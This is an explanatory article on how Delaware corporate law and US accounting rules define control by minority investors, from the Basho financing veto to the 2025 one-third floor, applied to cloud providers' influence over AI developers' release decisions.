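Elon Musk owned about 22 per cent of Tesla when it bought SolarCity, another company in which he had a large stake. In 2018 a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to argue that he controlled Tesla despite his minority stake, partly because he was also its founder, chairman and chief executive.

The functional approach dates back to at least the 1930s. According to an earlier post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), the US Supreme Court twice refused in that decade to rule out that a party with less than one-third of the votes could have control, and it treated contract rights and financial dependence as possible sources of control.

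### Basho: control through a veto on financing

Basho Technologies made database software and was running out of money. Its investor Georgetown lacked a majority of the votes in the relevant period, but used a contractual veto to cut off the company's other sources of funds. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster (2018), in *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC*, ruled that the investor had controlled Basho's decision to accept Georgetown's terms.

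Georgetown acquired the veto in June 2012, when it invested $5 million in a new class of preferred stock. Basho needed the consent of that class to issue shares of equal or higher rank, and Georgetown owned most of the class. Georgetown also had an option to invest more and the right to choose two directors. Georgetown's head, Chester Davenport, wrote that Basho's management "knows that with our blocking rights we control Basho".

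Georgetown then used the veto repeatedly.

1. The investment firm Updata offered $10 million. Georgetown refused consent, and Basho borrowed from Georgetown instead, with a loan it had to draw month by month.
2. A customer, Tokyo Electron, offered $3.75 million. Georgetown allowed the investment only after Basho had agreed to the loan.
3. A third investor, NewSpring, withdrew after Georgetown demanded complete control in any deal.
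4. A fourth, Southeast, made a better offer than Georgetown's own. Davenport told his team to "play along with them until time runs out", and Georgetown meanwhile delayed payments under the loan.
5. When Southeast gave up, Georgetown presented its terms again and demanded an answer in less than 20 hours. The board accepted.

Because Georgetown had control, it and Davenport had to prove that the terms were fair, and they failed. Laster awarded about $17.5 million in damages for the financing and another $2.8 million for what they did afterwards. Basho had gone into receivership in 2016, and its shares were worthless. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *Davenport v. Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC* (2019).

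Laster stressed that the veto would not have been enough by itself. Georgetown had also misled other investors, threatened managers, and influenced the bank that was supposed to find Basho new money. He added that a veto over new shares might matter little at a company that is profitable or has several sources of funding. It mattered at Basho because the company spent more than it earned and couldn't borrow elsewhere.

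His list of possible sources of control includes being a key customer or supplier, so his reasoning could extend to computing power. Suppose a developer has one cloud provider, and that provider can veto contracts with other clouds. The provider vetoes three such contracts, slows its own deliveries, and then offers more machines in exchange for control of the launch schedule. That would closely resemble Basho. Anthropic's position in late 2026 is different because it has several cloud suppliers and more than $100 billion in cash.

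OpenAI was more exposed between 2019 and 2023, when Microsoft was its only cloud provider and could veto major corporate changes. But Laster required proof that the investor had actually exercised control, and nobody has shown that Microsoft withheld money or computing power from OpenAI to force a decision. OpenAI's capped-profit company was also not a corporation, and Delaware lets businesses that aren't corporations limit fiduciary duties by contract.

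### The one-third floor since 2025

In March 2025 Delaware replaced this open-ended inquiry with a definition. Under section 144 of its corporation law, a controlling stockholder must meet one of three conditions:

- it has a majority of the votes in the election of directors, or of those directors who together can outvote the rest of the board;
- it has the right, by contract or otherwise, to choose directors who can outvote the rest of the board;
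- it has at least one-third of those votes and managerial authority over the business, which together give it power equivalent to a majority owner's.

Under the third condition, votes alone aren't enough, and neither is managerial power.

| Investor | Before 2025 | Since March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 per cent of the votes | Controller | Controller |
| 40 per cent, and runs the company | Probably a controller | Controller if its power equals a majority owner's |
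| 40 per cent, with no role in management | Possible on other evidence | Not a controller |
| 22 per cent, founder and chief executive | Possible | Not a controller |
| No votes, main cloud supplier, veto over financing | Unlikely without conduct like Georgetown's | Not a controller |

A supplier with non-voting stock meets none of the three conditions unless it has a separate right to choose most of the board. Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic's ordinary director elections, so agreeing to act together would not give them any. Microsoft is also unlikely to be OpenAI's controller, because its stake of about 27 per cent is below the one-third floor and the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors.

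The definition does fit some insiders. The OpenAI Foundation probably meets it. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board and the founders' company has 50.1 per cent of the general votes, so both may qualify. Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which let such companies skip some requirements for independent directors.

The change was controversial. Pollman and Will (2025) argue that Delaware should abandon the idea of control over a single transaction, the theory Laster used in Basho, because courts had built it through a chain of citations without considering its harmful effects. A clear minimum lets a lender or investor bargain hard without worrying that a court will later treat it as a fiduciary. But it also lets an investor stay just below one-third and use other sources of power.

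WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) reports that the court upheld the amendments on 27 February, including their retroactive effect. Some professors had argued that the amendments' definition of a controlling stockholder only determines who can use the statute's new protections from lawsuits, and that the older tests survive for everyone else. An article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025) called that claim "jaw-dropping". The professors can cite the phrase "for purposes of this section", which introduces the definition, but their critics have the stronger textual argument, because the section also provides that nobody shall be "deemed a controlling stockholder" without meeting the definition.

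A supplier outside the definition can still be sued for knowingly helping directors breach their duties, because the statute preserves such claims. Musk brought this kind of claim against Microsoft. Georgetown's victims could also still sue Davenport, who owed duties as a director.

Even a controlling stockholder is free to press for a dangerous release if every owner would profit from it equally, because courts look for a benefit that the other owners don't share. Extra marketplace fees for a cloud company might count as such a benefit, but a court would ask whether other shareholders lost money, and the risk to the public would matter only indirectly.

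### Moelis and contracts that bind a board

In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company agreed with its founder, Ken Moelis, that the board would get his approval before taking a long list of actions. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery ruled that much of the agreement was invalid because such broad limits on the board's authority belonged in the charter.

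The ruling alarmed companies with similar agreements. The court had suggested that the legislature could change the law, and the legislature did so later that year, as Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* recounts. The new section 122(18), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*, lets a company promise a stockholder not to take specified actions, or not to take them without the consent of a person named in the contract. The promise can't conflict with the charter or contain anything that Delaware law would forbid in a charter.

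On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the pension fund had waited too long to challenge the disputed terms. According to Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*, the court held that the terms were at most voidable, meaning valid until someone successfully challenged them, so a late challenge could fail. The court did not decide whether the terms had been lawful, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026). That question now matters less because the 2024 statute also covers older agreements that weren't already in litigation, as JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* notes.

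If a developer promised a cloud provider, in its capacity as a stockholder, not to delay a finished model by more than 60 days without the provider's consent, the promise would probably be valid under section 122(18) even if it weren't in the charter. The directors could still delay the model for 90 days, but the provider could sue for breach of contract. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have made such a promise. A launch date in an ordinary resale contract doesn't depend on the new statute to be valid, because the Moelis ruling concerned governance agreements, not commercial deals.

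Since 2024, Delaware law has made it safer for a company to give an investor a veto by contract, and since 2025 it has not counted an investor with that veto but few votes as a controlling stockholder. A company's statement that a cloud provider "does not control" it under Delaware law is therefore weak evidence that the provider has no say.

### Two accounting tests

US accounting rules set two tests for a minority stake. The first is whether the investor has *significant influence* over the other company's operating and financial policies. An investor is presumed to have it with 20 per cent or more of the voting stock and to lack it with less, but evidence can overturn either presumption. Signs of influence include a board seat, a role in making policy, large transactions between the two companies, exchanges of managers and technological dependence.

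An investor with significant influence normally uses the equity method, which means it reports its share of the other company's profit or loss in its own accounts. If a developer loses $10 billion in a year, an investor with a 27 per cent stake reports $2.7 billion of that loss.

The second question is whether the investor must *consolidate* the other company, adding all of its sales, assets and debts to its own. An investor with a majority of the votes usually must. A different test applies to a variable interest entity, roughly a business that can't finance itself from its own equity, or whose shareholders lack the usual power over it. The investor must consolidate such an entity if the investor both directs the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and bears losses, or receives gains, that could be significant to the entity.

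For an AI developer, those activities probably include training models and deciding when to sell them. The second test therefore comes closer than any other accounting rule to identifying who runs the models. But it can miss a veto, because if two unrelated parties must both consent to the important decisions, neither directs them alone and neither consolidates the developer. A cloud provider with a real veto over releases could therefore correctly leave the developer out of its consolidated accounts.

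### How the three investors account for their stakes

| Investor and developer | Treatment in 2026 | What it suggests about influence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | Equity method | Significant influence, but not control |
| Amazon in Anthropic | Notes at fair value; non-voting preferred stock at the last observed price | Little either way |
| Alphabet in Anthropic | Appears within its private investments, without Anthropic's name | Little either way |

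Microsoft used the equity method before OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, when its stake was in a limited liability company, according to a filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. This may have reflected OpenAI's legal form rather than Microsoft's influence, because investors in such companies often have to use the method even for stakes of a few per cent. om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft still used the method in March 2026, when it held about 27 per cent. Its use after the restructuring is better evidence of influence, and is consistent with Microsoft's admission to the UK authority that it could materially influence OpenAI.

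The profits are a poor guide to control. Microsoft reported that OpenAI added $7.6 billion to its net income in the last quarter of 2025, after reducing it by $0.9 billion a year earlier. Most of the increase came from a dilution gain. For example, an investor that owns a third of a company with $30 billion of net assets has a share worth $10 billion. If the company sells $30 billion of new shares and the investor's stake falls to 27 per cent, its share of the resulting $60 billion is $16.2 billion, and it books a gain of $6.2 billion. Microsoft booked its gain in the same quarter that it gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts.

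The equity method helps outsiders because it makes the developer a related party, so the investor must disclose important transactions with it. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft disclosed its revenue from OpenAI and the $6 billion OpenAI owed it, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP. That debt is about three months of bills at the year's average rate, so Microsoft was a substantial creditor as well as a shareholder and supplier.

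Amazon's accounts contain larger numbers but less information about influence, because the value of a holding does not measure any right to make decisions. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion on 30 September 2026, with $146.2 billion in notes and $92.5 billion in preferred stock. Anthropic recorded the same notes as a debt of $130.5 billion. The $15.7 billion difference shows how much these values depend on judgement.

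The significant-influence test covers common stock and shares that closely resemble it, so notes and preferred stock can fall outside it however much the two companies depend on each other. Amazon's accounting treatment therefore doesn't show that it lacks influence. Amazon has held common stock since Anthropic's November listing and will probably have to apply the test in its accounts for the end of 2026. Because its shares carry no ordinary votes, it will be presumed to lack significant influence, but its cloud contract and chips are evidence against that presumption.

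### Auditing one delayed release

Suppose a developer's board wants to delay a model from March to June because the safety tests are unfinished. A cloud provider objects. It owns 15 per cent of the developer in non-voting shares, holds $5 billion of the developer's notes, resells its models, and has promised another $2 billion if revenue reaches a target by June. An auditor with access to every document could reach any of four conclusions.

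| Finding | Documents that would show it | Effect on the delay |
|---|---|---|
| A direct veto | Charter or stockholder agreement that requires consent to change the launch plan | The board needs consent or must break a binding promise |
| An indirect veto | Investor agreement with a veto over borrowing or new shares, plus the developer's cash forecast | The provider can block money that the delay makes necessary |
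| A costly penalty | Funding agreement, notes and resale contract | The board can delay at a price |
| Persuasion | No relevant clause, but emails, call notes and board papers that record the objection | The board can refuse |

A penalty is easy to calculate once the terms are visible. If the delay costs the developer the $2 billion instalment, adds four percentage points of interest to the notes for three months ($50 million), and triggers $300 million in compensation to the reseller, the total is $2.35 billion. The auditor needs the developer's bank balance as well as the contracts, because a developer with $100 billion in cash can pay that, but for one with $1 billion the penalty works much like a veto.

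A later waiver or side letter could change the answer by cancelling the clause or adding one. The developer's safety policy could also change it by leaving release decisions to executives. The provider would then need to persuade only the chief executive, and the board might never vote.

### Finding a board that yields in advance

A provider's influence is hardest to detect when there is no objection to find. For example, a safety team might ask for a three-month delay. Before the board meets, a manager cuts the request to two weeks because the provider "will never accept" a longer delay. The directors see only the two-week plan and approve it unanimously, so the minutes contain no sign that the provider affected the decision.

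Delaware law requires an officer to record the proceedings of board meetings, but boards have wide discretion over how much of the discussion to include. Directors can also act without a meeting if they all consent in writing, which may leave a signed resolution but no record of debate. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's staff, so they have little legal reason to ask what an earlier draft contained. Managers therefore keep much of the real authority over decisions.

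To detect the change, an investigator would need:

- each draft of the safety team's request and of the board papers, with dates;
- the test results available when each draft was written;
- messages among managers about how the provider might react;
- notes of calls and meetings with the provider, including informal ones;
- forecasts of what the delay would cost under each contract.

The order of events matters most. If the request shrank after new test results arrived, the board may have had a safer model. If it shrank after a discussion of the provider's reaction, with no new results, the provider probably influenced the decision without asking for anything. One such case could be ordinary commercial caution. A pattern would be more convincing, for example if the developer regularly shortened delays for models that the provider resold but not for models sold only through the developer's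 own service.

Few people can gather this evidence. Delaware stockholders with a proper purpose may inspect some company records, but the 2025 amendments largely limit their access to formal records, such as minutes, papers given to the board and stockholder agreements under section 122(18). Private messages usually become available only through a regulator's demand or a lawsuit. The Basho trial drew on 866 joint exhibits and twelve depositions. The company had been in receivership for two years by the time Laster used Davenport's emails to establish who had been in control.
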